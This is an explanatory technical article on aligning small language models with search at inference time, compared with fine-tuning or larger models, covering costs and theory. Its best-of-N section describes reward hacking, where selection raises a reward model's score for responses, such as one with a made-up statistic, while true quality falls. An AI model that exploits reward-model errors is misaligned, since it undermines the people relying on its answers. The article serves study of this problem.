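# Aligning a small language model with search at inference time, compared with fine-tuning or using a larger model

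## Background on fine-tuning, reward models and search

Inference-time alignment means steering a language model's outputs as it generates them, without changing the model. It is one of three common ways to get better-behaved responses. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or they can use a larger model. Inference-time alignment is usually done by search. A small model writes many candidate responses to a prompt, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Search doesn't require training the small model, but each answer takes more computation to produce. The question is whether a small model with search can behave as well as a fine-tuned model or a larger one, and how much computation that takes.

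### How a model generates text, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. A prompt therefore fixes a distribution over responses, and two runs on the same prompt will usually give different text. Some of these responses are better than others, and search relies on that variation.

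Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which is a different goal from being useful to the person typing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this in GPT-3, using a method that became standard. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is still next-token training, but on examples of the wanted behaviour. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores a response to predict how good people would find it. Finally, the language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning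 algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training against a reward model learned from human preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Why rankings, when the contractors could have written more answers? Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct example. A reward model is typically a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. To turn comparisons into scores they mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

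P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. So comparisons can teach a reward model which of two responses to a prompt is better, but they do not determine whether a score of 3 on one prompt is worth more than a score of 2 on another.

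If the RLHF step maximised only the reward model's score, it would push the language model towards text that is unlike the reward model's training data and that the reward model scores unreliably. Developers therefore maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of response, according to Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

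Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the better response in each pair and lowers that of the worse, giving most weight to the pairs that the current model gets wrong.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N, the simplest search method, samples N complete responses to a prompt, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It does not change the model's weights. The model that generates the samples is called the base model, though it may already have been trained with SFT or RLHF.

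Take an invented case. Someone asks whether to run a race tomorrow on an ankle they twisted yesterday, and the base model produces four responses:

- "You'll be fine." Score −1.
- "See how it feels in the morning." Score 0.
- Two sentences advising rest, and a doctor if the ankle cannot bear weight. Score 1.
- The same advice over three paragraphs, with a made-up statistic about re-injury. Score 2.

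Best-of-4 returns the long answer, although a physiotherapist would probably have chosen the two-sentence one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) formalise this gap in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* by distinguishing the true reward, which is the quality one cares about, from the reward model, which only approximates it. Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, occurs when selection or training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. A larger N makes it easier to find responses that the reward model overrates, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get worse past a certain N.

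Best-of-N needs a reward model that correctly ranks the candidates for a single prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) illustrates how a scorer can fail at this and still look good. In a pool of four responses where the best has quality 0.90, a scorer that gives all four the same top score leaves best-of-N to pick at random, which yields an average quality of about 0.74. The same scorer can still correlate well with quality across a whole dataset if it does well on the easy prompts.

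The method comes from two OpenAI projects. Stiennon and colleagues, working on summaries of Reddit posts, used best-of-N as an easy way to test which measure of quality was worth optimising. Selecting by ROUGE, an older automatic score, stopped helping sooner and at a lower level of quality than selecting by a learned reward model. A year later, in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made best-of-N part of the finished system, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web. They presented it as a way to optimise against a reward model that needs no additional training but more computing per answer. Their best system used a model with 175 billion parameters (weights, whose number is the usual measure of model size), trained it by SFT on human demonstrations, and selected the best of 64 sampled answers to each question. Human judges preferred its answers to those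 of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Later methods score and select before the response is complete, on short blocks of text or along the branches of a tree.

### One target, two routes

RLHF and search look unrelated, but they aim at the same distribution over responses. The distribution that maximises the RLHF objective has an exact form:

target(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

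Here x is the prompt, y a response, and Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The target distribution is the base model's distribution with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) restates the proof in a few lines. For any distribution q, the average reward minus β times the divergence of q from the base model equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of q from the target. The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q is the target, so the target maximizes the objective. RLHF training therefore tries to adjust the model's weights until its distribution matches the target. DPO solves the same formula for the reward that a given model implies and substitutes that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels.

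Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that defining the target distribution and approximating it should be treated as separate problems. Reinforcement learning is then only one way to approximate the target. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, use the same target as the goal of inference-time alignment. Nobody can sample from it directly, because its normalizing constant, Z(x), is a sum over every possible response, so search approximates it by selecting from samples of the base model.

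The ankle example shows how close the approximation is. Suppose the base model gives only the four responses, with the probabilities in the table, and β is 1. Best-of-4 draws four times from this list, with repeats allowed.

| Response | Score | Base model | Target | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You'll be fine" | −1 | 30% | 6% | 1% |
| "See how it feels" | 0 | 40% | 22% | 23% |
| Short advice to rest | 1 | 20% | 30% | 42% |
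| Long advice, made-up statistic | 2 | 10% | 41% | 34% |

Both methods raise the average score from 0.1 to about 1.1, and the resulting distributions are similar but not identical. Best-of-4 moves slightly further from the base model for nearly the same gain, with a KL divergence of 0.57 compared with 0.48 for the other method.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proved that best-of-n sampling and fine-tuning with a KL penalty converge as responses grow longer, but for a toy model in which each token is independent of the others and the reward is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extended the result to models whose next token depends on the preceding ones. It also showed that for single-step outputs the two methods match exactly only when the scores follow a particular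 exponential-shaped distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a variant that gets closer to the distribution fine-tuning aims for. The variant picks among the candidates at random, with odds that rise exponentially with their scores, and the paper proves that its divergence from that distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The number of samples limits how far best-of-N can move from the base model, since its KL divergence from that model is at most log N − (N−1)/N, which is about 3.2 for 64 samples and only 5.9 for 1,000. A response that the base model gives once in 10,000 tries will take on the order of 10,000 samples to find. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this dependence on the base model's own candidates a fundamental limitation of sampling-based methods. Training and search also share a target that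 uses the reward model's score instead of the true reward, so both inherit the reward model's errors.

### What the studies measure

"Alignment quality" covers several things. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Quamar and colleagues tested harmlessness on prompts that invite dangerous or toxic answers. They also tested for positive sentiment in film reviews, which is easy to score but has little to do with alignment in the ordinary sense. Others measure how well a response follows instructions. *PaTaRM* (2025) compares reward models by having each choose the best of eight responses, then grading the choices on separate benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and IFEval.

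Two common measures are the average reward score and the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one system's response to another's. The judge is now usually a strong language model; Quamar and colleagues use GPT-4.1. A win rate can be interpreted only if the reader knows which system it is compared against. For example, Quamar and colleagues report a win rate of about 80% on one harmlessness dataset for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with their search method, compared against the same model without search.

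The remaining measure is human preference, which Liu and colleagues call the gold standard, though an expensive one. They also warn that judge models may have biases of their own. Human judgements are imperfect too. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons, and evaluators preferred longer summaries partly because of their length.

When a reward model selects the best of several responses, a higher score from that same model is very weak evidence of improvement, because taking the maximum raises the score automatically. If the scores were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best of four would still average 1.0 above the mean, and the best of a hundred 2.5, with no gain in quality. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates the same effect in benchmark testing, using two systems of identical true performance. Reporting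 the winning score on the data used to pick the winner inflated one system's result by 1.5 percentage points when it had tried 3 variants and by 4.0 when it had tried 50. Nakano and colleagues guarded against this with a second reward model, trained on separate data, and found that it predicted human preference well for best-of-N. A second reward model helps less if it shares the first one's faults, such as scoring longer responses higher, so human judgments or checks of a different kind are stronger evidence.

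### Three comparisons

The claim that search can replace fine-tuning or a larger model combines three comparisons, and a favorable result for search in one is weak evidence about the others.

The cleanest comparison is between search and fine-tuning on the same model. WebGPT made an early one, using the same reward model for both methods. Human judges preferred best-of-64 to the plain 175-billion-parameter model 68% of the time, and preferred a version trained by reinforcement learning to that same plain model 58% of the time. But best-of-64 used far more compute per answer, and the reward model was trained mainly on the kind of samples that best-of-64 chooses from, which may have favoured search.

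Comparisons between a small model with search and a larger model without it attract attention. Quamar and colleagues state that their method lets small models match the performance of models over 50 times their size. Such a result means less if the larger model had no alignment training, because that makes it easier to beat. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model with RLHF to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without RLHF, even though neither used search.

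The hardest test for a small model with search is a comparison with a larger model that has also had good alignment training, search, or both. Size tends to matter again once both models get the same treatment. In the summarisation work, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback beat a model ten times its size that had only had SFT. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for the larger model's. But a 6.7-billion-parameter model with the same feedback training beat the 1.3-billion one. Large models can use search too. Nakano and colleagues worked out how to divide a given computing budget per answer between model size and number of samples, and the efficient choices were 4 samples from a 760-million-parameter model, 16 from a 13-billion one and 64 from a 175-billion one.

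## How search methods work and what they cost

Best-of-N scores a response only when it is complete, so it finishes generating even a candidate that went wrong in its first sentence. Other search methods use the reward model to score partial responses. They differ mainly in how much text the base model generates between scoring steps and how many candidates they keep each time.

### Searching block by block

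Blockwise best-of-N generates the response in blocks of fixed length. The base model generates several candidates for the first block, the reward model scores each one together with the prompt, and the program keeps the best. The program repeats this for each later block, with every candidate continuing from the text already kept. Quamar and colleagues used four blocks of 32 tokens with 30 candidates per block, for a total of 4 × 30 × 32 = 3,840 generated tokens. Best-of-30 on complete 128-token responses generates the same number.

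A toy calculation shows why blockwise search can produce better responses with the same number of tokens. Suppose a good response needs four good blocks, and the base model produces a good block one time in ten, regardless of the preceding blocks. Only one complete response in 10,000 is good, so best-of-30 will almost never find one. With 30 candidates per block, each round has a 96% chance of including a good one, and all four rounds succeed 84% of the time. The calculation assumes that the reward model always ranks a good block first, which is a strong assumption for a model trained on complete responses. Blockwise search also cannot revise earlier blocks, so an opening that scores well but has no good continuation stays in the response.

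The budget can vary from block to block. Quamar and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a pep talk to a teenager who feels worthless and wants to quit school, and a budget of 12 block samples. An even schedule, [3,3,3,3], tries three candidates at each of four blocks. A front-loaded one, [6,3,2,1], tries six openings and then fewer continuations at each later block. The six openings in the example score from 0.05 ("If you feel worthless, just quit school") to 0.92 ("I'm proud you spoke up"). The even schedule selects an opening that scores 0.70, while the front-loaded one selects the opening that scores 0.92. The example slightly favors front-loading, since three openings drawn at random from those six would include the best one half the time and have an average top score of 0.85. Front-loading also leaves only one candidate for the last block, so no selection takes place there.

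Whether this trade helps depends on whether early blocks matter more than late ones. In the toy calculation they don't, and the front-loaded schedule that Quamar and colleagues used, [64,32,16,8], would succeed only 45% of the time, compared with 84% for the even one. They justify their schedule with experimental results. On 50 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the variance of the reward scores among candidates fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% by the fourth, which left less to gain from choosing among candidates in later blocks. The front-loaded schedule also beat the even one for most of the models they tested.

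### Keeping several branches

Reward-guided beam search protects against early mistakes by keeping more than one partial response alive. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, describe a common form of it, here with four candidates:

1. The base model generates four versions of the first step, such as one line of a mathematical solution.
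2. A process reward model, which scores unfinished responses or single steps, scores all four.
3. The program keeps the best two, discards the others, and has the base model generate two continuations of each.
4. The scoring and pruning repeat until there are four complete responses. The program returns the one with the highest weighted sum of step scores.

The number of live candidates stays at four, so the base model generates about as many tokens as in best-of-4. Other versions branch more widely. In the one Quamar and colleagues describe, each of k surviving branches gets k continuations, so every block after the first needs k² candidates. With k = 3 and four blocks, this requires 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 30 block samples, compared with 12 for blockwise best-of-3. Monte Carlo tree search requires even more computation, because it repeatedly plays out continuations of a branch to estimate its quality.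 Jeong and colleagues consider it less practical for services where users are waiting.

### Guiding every token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, an early paper on reward-guided generation, shrank the block to a single token. At each position the program takes the k tokens that the base model rates most probable, appends each one to the text so far, and has the reward model score the k results. Each token then gets a combined score:

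score(v) = LM(v | text so far) + w × r(text so far, v)

LM is the base model's score for token v, r is the reward model's score for the text with v added, and the weight w sets the balance between them. The greedy version keeps whichever of the k candidate tokens has the highest combined score. A random version draws one of the k tokens, with odds that rise exponentially with the combined score. Setting w to zero gives ordinary generation. Raising w increased the average reward up to a point, after which the reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours tokens that score well immediately at the expense of the whole response. They used k = 10 in their main tests, and raising it to 40 made little difference.

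Here the base model generates only one response. The extra computation comes from the reward model, which has to score ten candidates for every token, starting with the first word, when there is hardly any text to evaluate.

### The cost in FLOPs

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOPs (floating-point operations) for every parameter in the model, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A reward model needs about the same per parameter for each token it reads. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of the computing resources needed to generate long or repeated answers, uses this rule for the part that depends on model size.

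A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 14 GFLOPs (billion FLOPs) per token, or 420 GFLOPs per token position when it generates 30 samples. A 405-billion-parameter model generating one response needs 810 GFLOPs per token. Quamar and colleagues compared models of roughly these sizes. By this count, the small model with search uses about half as much compute as the large model without it. The two would use about the same amount at 58 samples.

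That leaves out the reward model, which reads every candidate:

| System | Generation (GFLOPs per position) | Scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, one sample | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 7B, 30 samples, 0.3B reward model | 420 | 18 | 438 |
| 7B, 30 samples, 7B reward model | 420 | 420 | 840 |
| 405B, one sample | 810 | 0 | 810 |

A small reward model adds about 4% to the compute, while one as large as the base model doubles it and eliminates the saving. The table assumes that the reward model processes each token once. If the software doesn't cache the reward model's earlier computation, a four-block search processes the first block four times, the second three times and so on, which multiplies the scoring compute by 2.5. This matters little with the 0.3B reward model that Quamar and colleagues used for harmlessness, but more with the 7B one they used for mathematics.

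The reward model can easily be the larger part of the system. Jeong and colleagues report that a 3B model came close to a 32B model on mathematics problems when it used beam search with eight candidates and a 7B process reward model. By the same rule, if responses are equally long, that search needs 8 × (6 + 14) = 160 GFLOPs per position, 2.5 times the 64 that the 32B model needs.

The rule predicts measured times for token-level guidance fairly well. Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS with ten candidate tokens took 1.9 times as long as ordinary generation with a 2.7B base model. Their reward models for that model family had 125 or 350 million parameters, for which the rule gives a factor of 1.5 or 2.3. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ARGS with a reward model as large as the 1B base model. The rule gives a factor of 11 for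 this setup, and the measured factor was 16. Summarising 100 Reddit posts took 32 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the base model alone. Each summary needed about 60 calls to the base model and 597 to the reward model.

Rashid and colleagues cut this to 5 minutes with a reward model that scores every possible next token in a single call. Another method they tested, CARDS, works on longer segments and resamples any that fall below a reward threshold. It made only 33 reward-model calls per summary but 305 base-model calls, and took 17 minutes.

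The comparison also depends on whether the large model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Only those weights count toward its compute per token. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that this reduces arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 20. A 405B model that used a tenth of its weights for each token would need 81 GFLOPs per token, slightly less than six samples from an ordinary 7B model.

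### When training pays for itself

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once but adds none per answer. In the timings by Rashid and colleagues, the models trained with DPO and with reinforcement learning took the same 2 minutes as the model without fine-tuning. Search takes little compute up front but extra compute for each answer, so which method uses less overall depends on how many queries the model will answer.

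Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, 2 to run the model forwards and about 4 to work out how each weight should change. SFT of a 7B model on 50 million tokens (say, 100,000 examples of 500 tokens) therefore costs about

6 × 7×10⁹ × 5×10⁷ = 2.1×10¹⁸ FLOPs.

Best-of-30 generates 29 more samples per query than the fine-tuned model does. At 500 tokens each, these cost

29 × 500 × 2 × 7×10⁹ ≈ 2×10¹⁴ FLOPs.

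Training breaks even with search after roughly 10,000 queries. A service that handles 1,000 queries a day would reach that number in about ten days, while one person asking a model on a laptop 20 questions a day would take about 500 days.

Model size cancels out of this calculation. The break-even point is 3D / ((N − 1) × L) queries, where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of samples and L the length of a response in tokens. This is about 100,000 queries for best-of-4 and under 5,000 for best-of-64. The calculation also assumes that the two methods give equally good answers.

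The estimate omits several computations, and including them would not always shift the result in the same direction. Scoring adds to the compute search uses. A 7B reward model would halve the break-even point to about 5,000 queries, though a 0.3B one would barely change it. If the software shares prompt processing among the samples, the base model processes the prompt only once, as it would without search, but the reward model must also process it.

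Search also needs a reward model. Rashid and colleagues say that reward models take less compute to train than language models with DPO or reinforcement learning, but their timings don't clearly support this. On the summarisation data, the reward model for ARGS took 90 minutes on four GPUs, and DPO took 150 minutes on one GPU of the same type. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model, shortened the DPO run. A developer who can download a suitable reward model doesn't need to train one.

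RLHF takes more compute per token than SFT, because the language model has to generate responses during training. The usual algorithm, PPO, also requires running a reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, and a critic, which estimates how well a partial response will turn out and must be trained too. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, training takes around 18 FLOPs per parameter per token: 2 each for generation, scoring and the frozen copy, and 6 each for updating the language model and the critic. One pass over 31,000 prompts, the number Ouyang and colleagues used, with 500-token answers would take about 2×10¹⁸ FLOPs. This is about the same as the total for SFT, so adding RLHF doubles the training compute and moves the break-even point to about 20,000 queries.

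FLOP counts also don't include the expense of paying people to write examples or compare responses, or training runs that fail. The developer has to repeat the fine-tuning whenever they want different behaviour. With search, they can swap the reward model or, as Quamar and colleagues suggest, change the weights on a combination of two.

### Why FLOPs can mislead

A modern GPU does arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. To generate one token, it has to read the model's weights and the attention cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so the model doesn't have to recompute them. When a GPU generates a single response, reading the weights takes most of the time, and much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. If it generates 30 responses together, it reads the weights once for all of them, so 30 samples take much less than 30 times as long. On a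 lightly used machine, search therefore takes less time than its FLOP count would lead you to expect. A busy service already fills its batches with other people's requests, so it doesn't have this spare capacity.

Each response needs its own attention cache, however, apart from the part that covers the shared prompt. Sadhukhan and colleagues add this to the FLOP count. Leaving out their smaller terms and those for the prompt, their cost model is

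cost ≈ 2 × P × N × L + I × D × N × L²

P is the number of parameters, N the number of samples, L the length of each sample, and D the size of the cache per token. I is the number of FLOPs the hardware can do in the time it takes to read one unit of memory. The first term is the familiar rule. The second grows with the square of L because generating each token requires reading the cache for all earlier tokens.

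A small model has far fewer parameters than a large one, but its cache shrinks much less. In the Qwen3 family, the 0.6B model takes up 1.2 GB and needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens. The 32B model has over 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 GB of cache for the same number of tokens. Counting only arithmetic on the weights, a 4B model can generate 24,000 tokens with the same resources that a 14B model needs for 8,000. With the cache included, the 4B model can generate only about 9,000.

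Sadhukhan and colleagues tested how this affects the choice between a larger model and more samples. They ran Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B on competition mathematics and programming problems, and calculated the resources needed on a current data-centre GPU. When they counted only FLOPs, sampling repeatedly from small models was the most efficient way to reach high accuracy. When they included memory traffic, it was better to move to a larger model first, up to about 14B, and only then to use more samples or longer reasoning. Choosing models this way achieved the same accuracy with as little as a third of the resources. They conclude that earlier work significantly overestimated the effectiveness of small models.

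This is the most serious objection to the simple 7B calculation, but it does not transfer directly to alignment. The threshold depends on the family of models, and was 7B for a set of reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The study counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct, so it avoided the errors and extra computation of a reward model. Its answers were also long. For outputs over 4,096 tokens, attention used 10 to 1,000 times as many resources as the weights. That ratio shrinks in proportion to length, so it would be about eight times smaller for a 500-token chat reply. The study also assumed a cloud service with large batches. On a personal computer, reading the weights can take up most of the resources, and Sadhukhan and colleagues accept that smaller models may suit that setting better. They also found that sparse attention, which reads only part of the cache for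 each token, makes small models competitive again.

Users care about latency, the time they wait for an answer, which FLOPs do not measure either. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, a preliminary analysis of reasoning models, argues that the most compute-efficient choice is not always the best for a working system. Best-of-N can run its samples in parallel, so in principle it takes little longer than a single response. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) lists reasons the wait can be longer in practice. The batch finishes only when its longest response does, and a larger batch is likely to contain a longer one. On a full server, some samples have to queue. The user also sees nothing until scoring is finished, whereas an ordinary chatbot can show its first words at once.

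Search that scores partial responses has to wait many times per answer. In beam search, every candidate must finish its step before the program can choose among them. Jeong and colleagues found that, with the 3B model and 7B reward model, waiting took up a median of about 20% to 55% of the running time, with a larger share on harder problems. Letting fast candidates continue before the scores are in reduced latency with one or two users, but it roughly doubled the number of candidates in progress, and with more than eight simultaneous requests it was slower than ordinary beam search. Jeong and colleagues recovered the benefit by dropping unpromising candidates early, sharing computation on identical text, and scoring in larger batches. For a 7B model with a 7B reward model, their system handled 1.87 times as many requests as an earlier system of the same kind.

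### Stopping weak candidates early

The most direct way to reduce the computation best-of-N needs is to stop generating responses that are going badly. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 responses to one prompt and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every response that scored lower at token 256 than the eventual winner did would have returned the same winner and saved about 85% of the tokens. But nobody knows the winner's score at token 256 in advance, and it differs from prompt to prompt.

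Speculative rejection prunes responses each time the GPU's memory is nearly full. Short texts need little cache, so the program can start with a large number of responses, such as 5,000. When the growing responses have nearly filled the memory, the reward model scores all of them, unfinished as they are, and the program stops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, such as the bottom half. The rest continue until memory runs short again. Once generation is finished, the program returns the surviving response with the highest score.

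Sun and colleagues ran this on a single GPU, which could hold 120 complete responses at once. With the 8B Llama 3 base model, ordinary best-of-N needed the equivalent of 16 to 32 GPUs, or about 2,000 to 4,000 samples, to reach the same reward score. Some of that gap may come from software, since they wrote an efficient program for their own method and used a standard library function for best-of-N.

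Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with those of best-of-120. The results were less uniform:

| Base model | Speculative rejection, win rate | Best-of-3,840, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56% | 53% |

The last row is closest to practice, because developers rarely deploy a model without any fine-tuning. The Instruct model had already been through alignment training and gave shorter answers, which left fewer chances to prune. Drawing 32 times as many samples also improved its results very little.

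The same idea works inside beam search. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025), the reward model scores each step after its first few tokens, and the program finishes only those with the highest scores. Because the partial steps are short and need little memory, the GPU can generate them in larger batches than the completions.

### Giving harder prompts more samples

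Some prompts get a good answer on the first try and others need dozens, so drawing the same number of samples (N) for every prompt wastes samples on the easy ones. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) illustrate this in *ABoN* with two prompts, one where a single sample succeeds 95% of the time and one where it succeeds 5% of the time. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts with at least one success is 1.72 out of 2. Drawing 10 samples for each prompt and giving the remaining 30 to whichever has not yet succeeded raises that number to 1.87 with the same total of 50 samples.

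Real reward scores fall on a scale rather than being pass or fail, so the method uses the initial samples to estimate the spread of scores for each prompt. It then allocates the remaining samples one at a time to the prompt where another sample should raise the best score most. Across 12 pairs of language model and reward model, it was competitive with splitting a 20% larger budget evenly across prompts.

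A program can also decide when to stop generating responses to a single prompt. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats this as a known problem in economics, in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep only the best one. If the distribution of prizes is known, the best policy is to stop at the first prize above a threshold τ, set so that the expected gain over τ from one more box equals the cost of opening it.

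Suppose a response's value is its percentile among the base model's responses to that prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected gain over τ from one more sample is then (1 − τ)²/2. If a sample costs 0.005 on the same scale, τ is 0.9, and the program stops after ten samples on average.

In practice, the distribution is unknown and reward scores are not comparable between prompts. Kalayci and colleagues therefore estimate the threshold as they sample and rescale each score relative to a high percentile for that prompt. On two sets of chat prompts, they matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer samples. *BEACON* (2025) uses a similar rule, which stops sooner when a prompt's scores vary less.

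If these savings held at 30 samples, the 7B model with a 7B reward model would need about 550 to 710 GFLOPs per position instead of 840, and would again use less compute than the 405B model.

Sampling one response at a time saves the most compute but takes the longest, and Jacobson and colleagues argue that doubling the wait to halve the compute is rarely worthwhile. They also note that the method of Raman and colleagues saves nothing for a single prompt. With no other prompt to take samples from, it always uses its full budget, in two batches, and takes twice as long as best-of-N. Jacobson and colleagues' method draws one batch and then decides whether to draw a second. The slower the first batch was, the lower the score it accepts without drawing another, so it uses less compute when the server is busy. In simulations on chat prompts, it matched the reward of best-of-N with a lower combined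 total of samples and waiting time.

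## What theory says about search, fine-tuning and imperfect rewards

If a reward model ranks any two responses exactly as the true reward would, the win rate of best-of-N follows from a counting argument. A short calculation also explains the limit on how far best-of-N can move from the base model.

### With a perfect reward model

Let best-of-N draw its N samples, and draw one more from the base model as the opponent. All N + 1 responses come from the same distribution, so each has the same chance of being the best. The opponent wins only when it is the best of them all, which happens one time in N + 1. Best-of-N wins the rest:

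win rate = N / (N + 1)

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that best-of-N beats a single sample from the base model at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 96.8% for 30 samples. Ties lower the win rate. On a yes-or-no question where the base model is evenly split, it is at most 75%, because the base model also gives the right answer half the time and each tie counts as half a win.

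The formula doesn't depend on the base model's quality. A terrible model with best-of-30 beats its own single samples 96.8% of the time, but the winning answers may still be terrible. The formula also holds only when the same reward is used to select the answers and to judge them. In WebGPT, best-of-64 should have won about 98% of comparisons judged by its own reward model, but human judges preferred it to the plain model only 68% of the time. The reward model's errors and the judges' inconsistency both contribute to that gap.

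For the distance from the base model, replace each response with its percentile u among the base model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of N has density N × u^(N−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the responses that best-of-N returns. The average of log u is −1/N, so

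KL = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For 30 samples this comes to 2.43 nats, the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound, because it assumes that no response comes up twice. In the ankle example, with four possible responses, the bound for best-of-4 is 0.64 and the true value is 0.57. The bound is close for long chat answers, which hardly ever repeat word for word. It was still loose at about 20 samples from a 9B Gemma model for "What is the capital of France?"

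The logarithm makes distance expensive. Each further nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7:

| Samples | Win rate | KL bound (nats) | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 96.8% | 2.43 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 99.8% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 10.0 | 4.3 |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Going from 30 samples to 60,000 roughly doubles the gain. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, experiments found that reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence in both search and reinforcement learning, and later work showed that this rate is an upper limit. But search has to repeat the computation that produces this divergence for every prompt, while fine-tuning does it once.

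A small divergence from the base model suggests that the model has kept its other abilities, so moving far from it is not a goal in itself. In an example with three possible responses, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-N's win rate at each KL divergence nearly matched the best achievable. Search therefore improves the win rate efficiently for each nat of divergence, but it can move the model only a few nats.

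Blockwise search can move further from the original model because the divergences of successive blocks add up. Four blocks with 30 candidates each can reach a divergence of up to 4 × 2.43 = 9.7 nats with the same compute as best-of-30. Beirami and colleagues note that blockwise selection generally reaches a similar trade-off with a tenth of the samples.

They also analyse a rule that keeps sampling until a score passes a threshold, much like the stopping rules that save compute. If a fraction w of responses pass, the rule needs 1/w samples on average, moves log(1/w) nats and wins 1 − w/2 of comparisons. With a threshold that one response in 30 passes, it wins 98.3% and moves 3.40 nats. With the threshold lowered so that the rule moves only as far as best-of-30, it wins 95.6% and needs 11 samples on average. The threshold rule therefore gives more reward than best-of-N for the same compute,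 but less for the same distance.

### Coverage

How many samples it takes to find a good response depends on coverage, the probability that the base model gives to good responses. If that probability is p, N samples have a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of including at least one good response. A 95% chance of finding one requires about 3/p samples. With p = 0.001, that is about 3,000 samples, while 30 samples would find one only 3% of the time.

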